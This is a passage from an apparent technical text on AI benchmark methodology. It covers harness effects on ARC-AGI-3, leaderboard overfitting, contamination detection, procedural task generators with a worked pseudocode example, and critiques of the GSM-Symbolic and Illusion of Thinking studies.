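ARC-AGI-3 went from nearly impossible to solved within a year. It is a set of small turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out even what counts as winning. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two finished it. The 110 private games are harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately different in kind.

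The score depends on how few actions the system needs. If a typical successful person needs h actions to finish a level and the system needs a, the system scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a cap. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July, 99.95% for GPT-6 in September and 100% for GPT-6.2 on November 17. These figures make progress look faster than it was, because scores depend heavily on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the following scores for one model on the same private games.

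| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and compresses long conversations. Neither harness tells the model how to play, so the difference in scores comes from memory. The right-hand column shows what GPT-6 Astra can do with the memory features its maker designed. The left-hand column is better for comparing models from different companies under the same restrictions. The March scores came from a setup that, like the Standard harness, carried over only the model's own reply, so the fairest measure of progress up to September is the rise from 0.5% to 62.7%.

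The March scores did not prove that models lacked every relevant ability. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built around a few public games. On another game it scored zero with or without the harness, so the harness supplied a strategy for some games rather than a general skill. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, has no strategy for particular games and works on private ones.

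Outsiders can't rule out that developers trained their models on thousands of home-made games like those in ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something similar happened, on purpose or not, with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the two earlier tests in the series. Gemini 3, given grids of numbers with no explanation, reasoned with the colours that those tests assign to the numbers. Even so, GPT-6 Astra, with the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels in the comparison with human players, so it can clearly learn an unfamiliar game of this type quickly, however it acquired the skill. ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress towards generalisation but not proof of general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals. A high score on a very different set of environments would be better evidence of a broad ability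 to learn.

### Choosing systems by their score on the same set

Developers can make a test set's scores misleading without training on any of its items. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a system, each with an 80% chance of answering any item correctly, and tests them all on the same 200 items. The best of the 20 will score about 85% on average. If the developer publishes only that score, it will be about five points too high, and the usual error bars don't account for the selection.

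*The reusable holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) treats repeated use of a test set as a case of adaptive data analysis, in which each analysis depends on the results of earlier ones. Here the developer adapts while the test stays fixed. The paper's remedy is to limit what each result reveals about the hidden data. The analyst works mainly from the training data, and a program uses the hidden data only to check whether a result holds there too. If the two figures agree closely, the program returns the training figure. Otherwise, it returns the hidden figure with random noise added.

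Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder*, also from 2015, showed how badly an ordinary leaderboard can mislead. On a test of 200 true/false questions whose leaderboard gives exact scores, a competitor could submit 100 sheets of coin-flip answers, reverse every sheet that scored under 50%, and then answer each question by majority vote of the sheets. The expected score is about 71%, because each sheet's score reveals a little about the correct answers and the vote combines that information. The competitor would not have read a single question and would average 50% on new ones.

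The Ladder mechanism shows a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a margin of five points, fewer than one in ten answer sheets filled in by coin flips would raise a displayed score of 50%, and hardly any would raise it again. The mechanism also hides real improvements smaller than the margin.

One test of how much harm reuse does comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs on which researchers tuned image classifiers for years. In 2019 Recht and colleagues, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and each point of improvement on the old set went with slightly more than one point on the new set. If researchers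 had mostly been fitting their models to the old images, later improvements should have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder. A general fall in scores on a replacement set is therefore weak evidence of overuse or contamination, while an unusually large fall for one system is much more suspicious.

ImageNet is reassuring about reuse, but it says little about language models that may have read the test.

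### Hiding items, replacing them and looking for traces

The simplest protection is to keep the items secret. In NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme, outside organisations supply unpublished datasets and developers submit models, which NIST tests in a closed environment. NIST's road map of July 24, 2026 describes the first three tests, which use images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, and gives results from a single model. NIST eventually aims to have hundreds of tests.

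But secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding faults in the items. They could audit SWE-Bench Pro because its tasks were public. Secrecy also doesn't stop developers from repeatedly selecting the versions that score best, if they can submit many and see every score. It may not delay saturation either. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that private benchmarks lasted longer, though only four of their 60 were private.

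Another approach is to keep replacing the items. LiveBench takes questions from recent sources such as maths competitions and news articles, and updates them regularly. LiveCodeBench records when each of its programming-contest problems appeared, so an evaluator can use only problems newer than a model's training data. The dates also help to expose contamination. When LiveCodeBench's makers tested a DeepSeek model in 2024, its performance dropped sharply on problems published after August 2023, shortly before the model's release. A drop like that is most telling when other models don't show it, because newer problems may simply be harder. Refreshing also sacrifices the direct comparison with older systems, unless someone runs those systems on the new items. (Changing the names and numbers in known questions is cheaper, but brings problems of its own.)

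When the items are already public, an evaluator might use a contamination detector. Most detectors rely on the assumption that a model is more confident about text it has trained on. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten of them by training models on half the questions in six benchmarks and checking whether the detectors could tell the halves apart. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a question from the trained half above one from the other half, so guessing would score 50%.

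The best contamination detector, which used information about what the training data looked like, initially scored 89%. A simpler one that relies on the model's confidence scored 75%. Wang and colleagues then briefly trained the contaminated model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for right answers on clean problems. The two scores fell to 80% and 61%, and with more training the simpler detectors came close to chance. The contaminated model still averaged 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a model trained only on clean data. The main cause of the drop in detection was clipping, a common feature of reinforcement learning that limits how much a single update can change the model. Without clipping, the simpler detector lost only about two points instead of 14.

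Contamination was even harder to detect when it happened at the end of training. Wang and colleagues trained finished reasoning models on benchmark questions with worked reasoning. One model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, yet nearly all the detectors did little better than chance. The model had also become more confident on questions it hadn't seen, so there was little difference between seen and unseen questions to detect. A negative result from a detector is therefore poor evidence that a reasoning model is uncontaminated. The models tested were fairly small, but nothing in the result suggests that larger ones would be easier to check.

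### Near-duplicates in the training data

Training on some of a benchmark's questions can also make a model more accurate on the others. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the training data contain a benchmark problem in different words or code, which they call soft contamination. For example, one item in MBPP, a set of short programming problems, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data might contain a function that does the same thing under another name.

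Researchers searched the training data of Olmo 3, whose developers make that data public. The search covered all the later-stage data and a 1% sample of the rest. Every MBPP problem had at least one near-duplicate in the data, as did 76% of the problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. Developers normally use filters that look for matching strings of text, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of these near-duplicates.

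To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworked versions of half the puzzles in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form. Its accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on that half and by the same amount on the other half. They then tried a more realistic amount, four near-duplicates of each puzzle in 10,000 training examples. They estimated this amount from MBPP because Olmo 3's own data contained no near-duplicates of MuSR. Three models were 10 to 11 points more accurate on the untouched half than the same models trained on clean data, though part of Olmo 3's gap arose because the clean version got worse. Near-duplicates of the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic gave no real benefit and sometimes lowered scores.

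Comparing old items with new ones of the same kind works well for detecting memorised answers, but it would miss this problem. The model has become better at MuSR puzzles, so its accuracy on similar puzzles has risen too, but this doesn't show that it has become better at reasoning. Private items help only if they differ in kind from anything public, as the ARC Prize Foundation tried to ensure with ARC-AGI-3.

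Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a related control test alongside the benchmark, to see whether the gain carries over. Their control for MuSR was a set of detective stories, on which scores stayed flat. But Olmo 3 barely beat guessing on those stories, so the test might have missed a real improvement. Their control for MBPP was HumanEval, another set of programming problems. Accuracy on it rose from 55% to 67%, so the model may have learned to program better from the near-duplicates.

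## Generating new tasks at test time

A procedural protocol replaces the file of items with a generator, a program that makes new items for each test. A system can't recall the answer to a problem that didn't exist during its training. Practice on similar problems can still help, though, as it did for Olmo 3 on the MuSR puzzles.

Researchers used the method in games before they applied it to language models. Procgen, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates every level, so that researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. DyVal, from 2023, uses graphs to generate maths, logic and algorithm problems for language models. Each node holds a value or an operation, and a larger graph gives a harder problem.

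### Building a generator

The evaluator first chooses a family of tasks whose answers a program can compute or check, such as arithmetic, route planning or Sudoku. This requirement excludes many tasks, and Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Reasoning Gym* that generators struggle with tasks that need creativity or a lot of specialist knowledge.

The evaluator then states the distribution of every parameter. "A starting number from 10 to 99" is incomplete because it doesn't specify whether all 90 numbers are equally likely. Drawing each parameter separately can also produce nonsense, such as a beam with the weight of steel and the stiffness of rubber. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder et al., 2025) contains 150 templates for engineering problems. When a problem involves a material, the program picks one from a table and takes all its properties from the same entry.

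Difficulty controls are parameters that should make a problem harder, such as the number of steps. In a procedural test, the evaluator sets them beforehand. They need enough range to remain useful as systems improve. *WeightBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can analyse and edit neural networks, increases difficulty exponentially. In one task, the agent traces inactive neurons through 3 layers at level 1 and 9 at level 2. The current maximum is 24 layers, so this control reaches its limit at level 3.

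The program should compute the answer from the same numbers it puts in the text. If a puzzle has several right answers, the program needs to list them all or check whatever the system submits.

Some draws make no sense, such as a girl who gives away more stickers than she has, so the program has to detect them and draw again. Redrawing can change the mix of problems. Suppose one-step problems start with a number from 10 to 99, and a quarter of them divide it by 2, 3, 4 or 5. If the program throws away the whole problem whenever the division leaves a remainder, about two thirds of the division problems disappear, and their share of the test falls from 25% to about 10%. If it keeps the operation and redraws only the numbers, the share stays at 25%.

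A pilot matters even more for a generated test than for a fixed one, because one mistake in a template spoils every problem made from it. For *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) made templates of school maths problems in 15 languages. They generated 20 instances of each template, gave them to Claude Opus 4.8, and reviewed by hand every template on which it made a mistake. One question asked how much more likely one result of rolling a die was than another. A reader could answer with a ratio or a difference, so the researchers added "expressed as percentage points".

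Gull and colleagues checked their templates more thoroughly. A program tested each template at 500 seeds for arithmetic and formatting errors, and three language models then reviewed the code and sample problems. Three experts in each branch of engineering then solved one instance of every template by hand before seeing its answer. Every expert also rejected all four of the deliberately faulty templates included for each branch, without knowing which they were. In the first round, a majority of experts rejected 15 of the 147 templates that the language models had passed, so a review by language models alone would have let through many templates that needed more work.

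### A complete small generator

The following program makes sticker problems of one to ten steps. Half of them end in a division, and half contain an irrelevant number, which the earlier arithmetic tests lacked.

```
make_item(seed, L):                      # L = number of steps, 1 to 10
    rng   = random_generator(seed)
    name  = rng.choose("Maya", "Lena", "Rosa")
    ops   = L draws from {find, give}, equally likely
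    if rng.chance(1/2):  ops[L] = share
    extra = rng.chance(1/2)              # include an irrelevant number?

    repeat
        start = rng.integer(10, 99)
        n[i]  = rng.integer(2, 9)  for i = 1 to L
        total = start
        valid = true
        for i = 1 to L
            if ops[i] = find:   total = total + n[i]
            if ops[i] = give:   total = total - n[i]
            if ops[i] = share:
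                if total mod n[i] is not 0:  valid = false
                total = total / n[i]
            if total < 1:  valid = false
    until valid

    text = one sentence for start, then one for each step
    if extra:
        b = rng.integer(2, 9)
        insert "Her brother has {b} stickers of his own."
            before a randomly chosen step
    add "How many stickers does {name} have now?"
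    return text, total, and a record of seed, L, ops, n and extra
```

With L = 4, it can produce this problem:

> Maya has 31 stickers. She finds 8 more. She gives away 4. Her brother has 5 stickers of his own. She finds 7 more. She sorts her stickers into 6 equal piles and gives away all but one pile. How many stickers does Maya have now?

The program computes 31 + 8 = 39, 39 − 4 = 35, 35 + 7 = 42 and 42 / 6 = 7, so the answer is 7. It chooses the operations before the loop and redraws only the numbers, which keeps the share of division problems at one half.

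A pilot might still reveal a weakness. System A, which adds in every number it finds, would have 47 stickers before the last step. Since 47 isn't divisible by 6, the system could detect its mistake from the remainder. If the brother had 6 stickers, the same mistake would lead to 48 and a plausible answer of 8. The evaluator could therefore redraw the brother's number until the mistaken calculation also gives a whole number.

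For the real test, the evaluator might call the program with 50 different seeds at each length, which gives 500 problems. Using the same number at each length prevents a run from being easier just because it has more short problems.

The program should also discard repeats, which are more common than one might expect. The template for Maya's packs of stickers had 7,920 versions, yet 100 random draws from it have a 47% chance of including a repeat. Gull and colleagues skipped 549 repeated questions among 15,000 draws.

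### The same seeds or fresh ones

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. The same program with the same seed produces the same items, so a list of seeds identifies a test set.

If every system gets the same seeds, the evaluator can compare the systems question by question, with the same gain in precision as on a fixed test. But the questions are no longer new after the first run. A developer that hosts its own model can see them and train the next version on them.

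Using a fresh seed for each system prevents this, but then part of the difference between two systems' scores comes from one getting easier problems. A reasonable compromise is to test several systems at about the same time with one secret seed, then choose a new seed for the next group. Retesting one or two of the old systems with the new seed would help in comparing scores across groups.

The evaluator can keep a seed secret and still prove later that it didn't change. Gull and colleagues drew their test with a private 128-bit seed and published its hash, a value that is easy to compute from the seed but impractical to reverse. They plan to release the seed when the paper is formally published, so that others can check it against the hash and regenerate the test. A short seed would be unsafe, because someone with the generator could try all of the roughly four billion possible values of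 a 32-bit seed. Publishing hashes of individual questions carries a similar risk, since anyone could hash all 7,920 versions of Maya's problem and see which one matched.

For others to repeat a run, the evaluator has to publish the generator's code, seeds, parameter settings and any data tables, along with the prompts, scoring rules and harness settings. Others also need to know the versions of the programming language and its libraries, because an update can make the same seed produce different numbers. Publishing the generated items as well avoids that problem.

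### Why more instances can't replace more templates

A generator can make thousands of problems from one template, but they provide much less information than the same number of unrelated problems. To see why, suppose the evaluator draws k instances from each of T templates. The system's expected score varies across templates with standard deviation σ_B. Within a template, scores on single instances vary around that expected score with standard deviation σ_W, because the numbers in the problem change and the system's answers are partly random.

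Averaging k instances shrinks only the variation within the template, so the average for one template has variance σ_B² + σ_W²/k. Averaging over T independent templates divides this by T:

variance of the mean = σ_B² / T + σ_W² / (Tk)

The formula matches the one for generalized accuracy, with templates in place of items and instances in place of attempts. If both standard deviations are 0.3, which fits a system that solves about 76% of the problems, the standard errors are as follows.

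| Templates | Instances of each | Total problems | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.2 points |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 3.0 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 1.4 |

With 100 templates, the error can't fall below 3.0 points, however many instances the program generates. Treating the 5,000 problems in the second row as independent would give an error of only 0.6 points.

The evaluator can estimate the standard error by averaging the scores for each template and dividing the standard deviation of those averages by √T. This estimate includes both kinds of variation. But *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual error bars, including those that allow for groups of related questions, can be unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points.

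Enevoldsen and colleagues found that testing a model on a single template can reveal little about its accuracy. They predicted each model's accuracy in a language from its results in other languages, with an average error of 6.0 points. Adding 20 instances of one template in that language raised the average error to 8.4 points, while adding 20 instances of each of 20 templates lowered it to 2.7.

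However, extra instances are useful for measuring consistency. Gull and colleagues gave each system 15 instances of each template. GPT-5.4 mini averaged 96.9% but solved all 15 instances for only 72% of the templates. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 98.8% and solved all 15 for 90% of the templates. With one instance of each template, the two systems would have looked almost equally dependable.

### Fresh items and difficulty curves

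New items can correct a ranking that memorisation has reversed. In an experiment in *CoEval* (2026), a model that had memorised a benchmark scored 100% on it, while GPT-4o mini scored 84.5%. On new items, the memorising model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini scored 81%. Memorisation accounts for only about 16 points of the first model's 26-point drop, because a version of the same model that had not memorised the benchmark also dropped 10 points. Language models wrote the new items, but a program that generates problems serves the same purpose.

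A generator also lets the evaluator plot accuracy against difficulty. On the imaginary arithmetic test, the curves would show the sharp limits of A and B. Their averages alone could also have come from systems that made occasional mistakes at every length. If a system scores 100% across the whole range, the evaluator can extend the range without writing a new test.

Real systems usually become less accurate as problems require more steps, but their accuracy can fall even when the individual steps get no harder. For example, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, solves 81% of four-step problems and 66% of eight-step ones.

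Evaluators who don't want to write their own generators can use Reasoning Gym, a library of more than 100 generators with programs that check the answers. Its settings control difficulty, structure and style, for example the number of points in a graph, the depth of a proof or the names of variables. Stojanovski and colleagues found that the drop in performance from easy to hard settings varied greatly by subject. For o3-mini, a 2025 model, it was 72% on code but 26% on algorithms. Each task is a single text question and answer, so the library can't test longer conversations or the use of images.

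Reasoning Gym is mainly for training models, so a high score may partly reflect practice on the same generators. *Reasoning Core* (2025) argues that libraries of puzzles, games and templates offer limited variety. Its own library has fewer but broader tasks, such as planning in randomly generated domains, and lets difficulty vary continuously.

### BeyondBench and 101 language models

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) used generators to test 101 language models, 85 of them open-source. The Easy suite has 29 tasks, such as adding or sorting lists of numbers. The Medium suite has five kinds of number sequence in 49 variations, and the Hard suite has ten kinds of puzzle in 68 variations, including Sudoku and colouring a graph so that no two connected points share a colour.

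For the easy tasks, the program computes the answer directly. For puzzles such as Sudoku, it translates the rules into constraints and uses a solver to find every solution. It skips a puzzle with no solution and accepts any valid answer to a puzzle with several, such as any of the 92 ways to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. According to Srivastava and colleagues, DyVal had no such check.

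BeyondBench also estimates the length of a solution in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If the estimate exceeds 85% of the model's limit, the program multiplies the size of the problem by 0.8, rounds down and tries again. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At about 12 tokens per move, 12 disks need about 49,000 tokens. For a model that can write 32,768 tokens, the rule would reduce the puzzle to nine disks, which need about 6,100. Srivastava and colleagues treat eight disks as the safe maximum for such models.

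This stops a model from failing just because it ran out of space. But models with different limits may get problems of different sizes even with the same seed, so a fair comparison has to account for the sizes.

Open-source models answered 1,000 problems per task variation and commercial models 100 per task. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how current systems perform.

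| System | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with tools | 97.3% | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5 without tools | 88.4% | 61.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.3% | 75.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80.5% | 46.2% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.6% | 30.3% | 16.4% |

Srivastava and colleagues report that GPT-5 beat the best open-source model, GPT-OSS-120B, by 12 points on the Hard suite when it used tools such as code execution. Without them, GPT-5 scored nine points lower than GPT-OSS-120B.

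Larger models usually did better, but with diminishing returns. In the Qwen3 family, going from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters added 17.5 points to the overall score, while going from 14 to 32 billion added only 1.8. A version of Qwen2.5-72B with extra maths training scored five points lower than the ordinary version.

The effect of puzzle size on accuracy varied widely by task. Models typically solved 80–90% of 4×4 Sudoku puzzles but fewer than 10% of 9×9 ones. On graph colouring, GPT-OSS's accuracy fell less steeply, from 100% with 12 points to 77% with 40. On cryptarithmetic, in which each letter of a written sum stands for a digit, its accuracy rose from 78% to 90% as the words got longer. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the extra structure may help, since longer words give the solver more clues. An evaluator who assumed that longer words were harder would have put the difficulty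 levels in the wrong order.

A less well-supported claim is that models scoring over 90% on benchmarks like GSM8K reach only about 50% on "equivalent" generated tasks. The comparison uses the Hard suite, whose puzzles have little in common with GSM8K's word problems, so the gap isn't evidence of memorisation.

Srivastava and colleagues claim that their tasks resist contamination largely because each has, by their estimate, more than 10¹⁵ possible instances. But many instances can share the same solution. For example, the queens puzzle is a single problem for each board size unless some queens are already on the board, so a model that remembers one solution per size can solve it every time. The main results also all use seed 42. Anyone can regenerate those problems from the published code, so an evaluator testing a new model should choose another seed.

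A new seed doesn't prevent developers from training on the generator's other problems. Srivastava and colleagues measured the effect of this by training five models on 66,000 problems generated with a different seed from the test's. Qwen2.5-7B's overall score rose from 36% to 57%, although none of the test problems had appeared in its training. Its score rose by 28 points on the Easy suite, 38 on Medium and 12 on Hard.

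They count this as resistance because the same model reached 99% on GSM8K after training on the test questions. They also regard learning a general method as a real gain in ability, which is fair if the claim is about sorting lists or solving Sudoku. The 21-point rise is a problem for a claim about reasoning in general, since it may come entirely from practice on the kinds of tasks this generator makes.

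## When generated tasks measure something else

Practice on a generator can make a system look better than it is, but a generator can also make a system look worse, because changing the numbers in a problem may make it harder. Two studies by researchers at Apple drew broad conclusions about reasoning from generated tasks, and both started disputes about what the tasks had measured.

### The GSM-Symbolic experiment

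In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school maths questions from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. Of the 25 models they tested, 22 scored lower on the variants than on the originals. They also made versions with extra steps, and versions with an added clause meant not to affect the answer.

| Model | Originals | Variants | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
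|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

In one problem with an irrelevant clause, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

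Mirzadeh and colleagues argued that anyone who understands a problem can still solve it when the numbers change. Since the models often couldn't, they suggested that the models were copying steps from similar problems in their training data rather than reasoning logically. Changing only the names hurt performance less than changing the numbers, which supported their argument.

### How larger numbers can look like weak reasoning

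The new numbers were meant to be close to the old ones, but each template had to produce 50 valid variants, which is hard with small numbers. Suppose that in one question, 4 friends share 12 stickers equally. There are 15 combinations of 10 to 14 stickers and 3 to 5 friends, but only three of them (10 ÷ 5, 12 ÷ 3 and 12 ÷ 4) give each friend a whole number of stickers. The evaluator has to widen the ranges, mostly upwards, because nobody can have fewer than zero stickers.

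Suppose a system always chooses the right steps but sometimes makes arithmetic errors. It gets 99% of calculations right with two-digit numbers and 97% with three-digit numbers. On problems with four calculations, it scores 0.99⁴, or 96%, with the smaller numbers and 0.97⁴, or 89%, with the larger ones. An evaluator who sees only the final answers could easily mistake this drop for a failure of reasoning or a sign that the system had memorised the original problems.

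One of the templates that Mirzadeh and colleagues printed has this problem. The original question involves 62 toys, but the template draws the total from between 100 and 500, so it can't produce the original question. Desi Ivanova and two colleagues pointed this out in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts. They measured how accurately two models added numbers of different sizes, and used the results to predict how much the larger numbers would lower accuracy on this template. They predicted a loss of 4.5 points for Phi-3.5-mini, not far from its actual drop of 5.9 points across all the templates, but only 0.8 points for Llama3-8B-instruct.

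Mirzadeh and colleagues had anticipated the objection and checked the calculations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote in its answers. They found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% correct on the variants. At those rates, the model would get four calculations in a row right 95.7% of the time on GSM8K and 93.4% of the time on the variants. If every arithmetic error makes the final answer wrong, arithmetic would explain about two points of the eight-point drop they reported for this model.

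### Testing the drop again

Each model's score on the originals came from only 100 answers. At a score of 80%, the standard error is 4 points, so a drop of 6 points could be luck. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact when they tested for significance, and found most of the drops significant. The ICLR Blogposts analysis allowed for uncertainty in both scores and found that three models did significantly worse on the variants, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant difference. Taken together, the models still gave weak evidence of a drop.

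In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results were not significant under these assumptions, but rejected the assumptions. They argued that someone who truly understands a question gets every renamed version right, so it makes no sense to treat the answers as weighted coin flips. This may be a fair description of perfect understanding, but a score based on 100 answers is still imprecise.

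*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran 20 of the models. It used a mixed-effects model that gave each template its own difficulty, so that hard templates wouldn't distort the comparison. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and scores fell by about five points on average. The change was statistically significant for eight models, but only for Phi-2 after a correction for testing 20 models at once.

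The other models may also have been affected, because a test with 100 originals can easily miss a five-point drop. Nineteen of the 20 scores fell, which suggests that the falls weren't all due to chance. But the models all faced the same questions, so any feature that made the variants harder would have lowered most of the scores together.

One such feature was the size of the numbers. Długosz and colleagues found a clear shift towards larger whole numbers in the variants. When they allowed for number size, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. It remained significant for Phi-2, but disappeared when Phi-2 wrote a short Python program to do the arithmetic for each problem, scoring 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants. For two other models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, the researchers found no better explanation than patterns learned in training.

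The repeat also casts doubt on some of the original figures. Mirzadeh and colleagues' table lists 25.6% on the variants for both Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version, although they scored 50% and 33% on the original questions. This looks like a copying error. In the repeat, Gemma-7b's drop shrank from 24.4 points to 0.3. The two versions of Llama3-8B also have the same score in the table, and in the repeat the base version's 13.6-point gain became a 7.6-point loss. Gemma-7b and Llama3-8B account for two of the four significant differences in the ICLR Blogposts analysis.

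### When an irrelevant clause is relevant

All 25 models did significantly worse when a problem contained a clause meant to be irrelevant, and the effect is much too large to be luck. It is still unclear whether the clauses were really irrelevant, and outsiders can't check because Apple did not release these problems.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes an attempt to recreate them. Claude Opus 4.6 added a clause to each of 1,000 problems, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause could reasonably affect the answer, and passed only the 117 problems where it could not. In one rejected problem, the added clause was that officials had reviewed three of a basketball player's baskets and confirmed them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which plausibly changes his total. On the unfiltered problems, the drop was about as large as in the original study. On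 the 117 that passed, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between zero and two points, which was not a significant drop.

The other language models did ignore these clauses, but the filter may have made that too easy, because it used a language model to choose clauses that seemed safe to ignore. The test also had so few problems that it could miss a drop of several points. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* defends the models by arguing that nobody would mention the small fruit unless it mattered. That argument works for the basketball player but not for Oliver, because small kiwis still count toward his total.

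Part of the original claim still holds, since many 2024 models did somewhat worse on the variants and an extra clause could mislead even the best of them. The conclusion that the models were not reasoning has much weaker support, because larger numbers, memorised originals and ambiguous wording could each have produced part of the effect.

### The Illusion of Thinking

Several of the same researchers moved on to puzzles. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) wanted problems whose size they could control, partly because they couldn't tell why models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, a maths contest, than on the 2024 edition. The newer problems might have been harder, or the models might have seen the older ones in training. (People did better on the 2025 contest, which points to training.)

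The researchers used four puzzles: the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, one that involved swapping rows of checkers, and one that involved restacking blocks. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. A simulator checked every move. The researchers compared reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, with ordinary versions of the same models, and collected 25 answers for each puzzle size.

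The ordinary versions did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, both scored zero. As puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models were limited by their reasoning rather than by the token limit. They also reported that giving the models an explicit algorithm did not help.

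Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. The most damaging point was that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, the boat size used in the larger puzzles, so the models scored zero on impossible puzzles. A simple program could have prevented this by checking whether each puzzle had a solution. With six pairs, each of the 12 people and the boat is on one of two banks, which gives 2¹³ = 8,192 arrangements, few enough for a computer to search in a moment.

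Lawsen's argument about output limits is weaker. At about 10 tokens per move, the limit of 64,000 tokens rules out Tower of Hanoi puzzles with 13 or more disks. But most models failed before nine disks, which need only about 5,000 tokens. An earlier version of the reply put the limit at six or seven disks because it assumed that models had to write out the whole list of moves again at every step. Lawsen dropped that assumption after readers objected, and now argues that models cut their answers short before reaching the limit. In one repeat of the experiment, a model wrote that the pattern continued but it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

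A small, constant error rate could also produce a sharp collapse. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it completes 88% of seven-disk puzzles, 36% of ten-disk puzzles and under 2% of twelve-disk puzzles, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The drop looks like a sudden loss of ability, even though the model is as accurate on each move as before. But this wouldn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles grew.

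Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle instead of a list of its 32,767 moves. Accuracy was very high, though Lawsen admits to running only a few trials. The models evidently knew the method, but the program is a standard textbook exercise, and writing it is a different task from carrying out thousands of moves without a mistake. Testing whether a model can follow a long procedure by itself still requires asking for the full list of moves.

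Later work supports one side on River Crossing and the other on the Tower of Hanoi. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms that the original River Crossing tests included unsolvable cases, and reports that models could solve very large versions when tested only on solvable ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still had trouble at around eight disks even when they could work in smaller steps, so output limits don't fully explain the failures.

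The number of moves was a poor measure of difficulty. As Lawsen points out, each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while a puzzle with far fewer moves can require search. The block-stacking prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is far harder to find than a solution of any length, but the scoring program accepted any valid solution. A model that tried to follow the instruction could waste effort on a requirement that didn't affect its score.

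### Searching for variants that fail

A random sample of variants estimates a system's average success rate but can miss rare failures. In *LPDS* ("logic-preserving difficulty scaling"), Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) search each template for these failures by changing names and numbers but not the steps of the solution.

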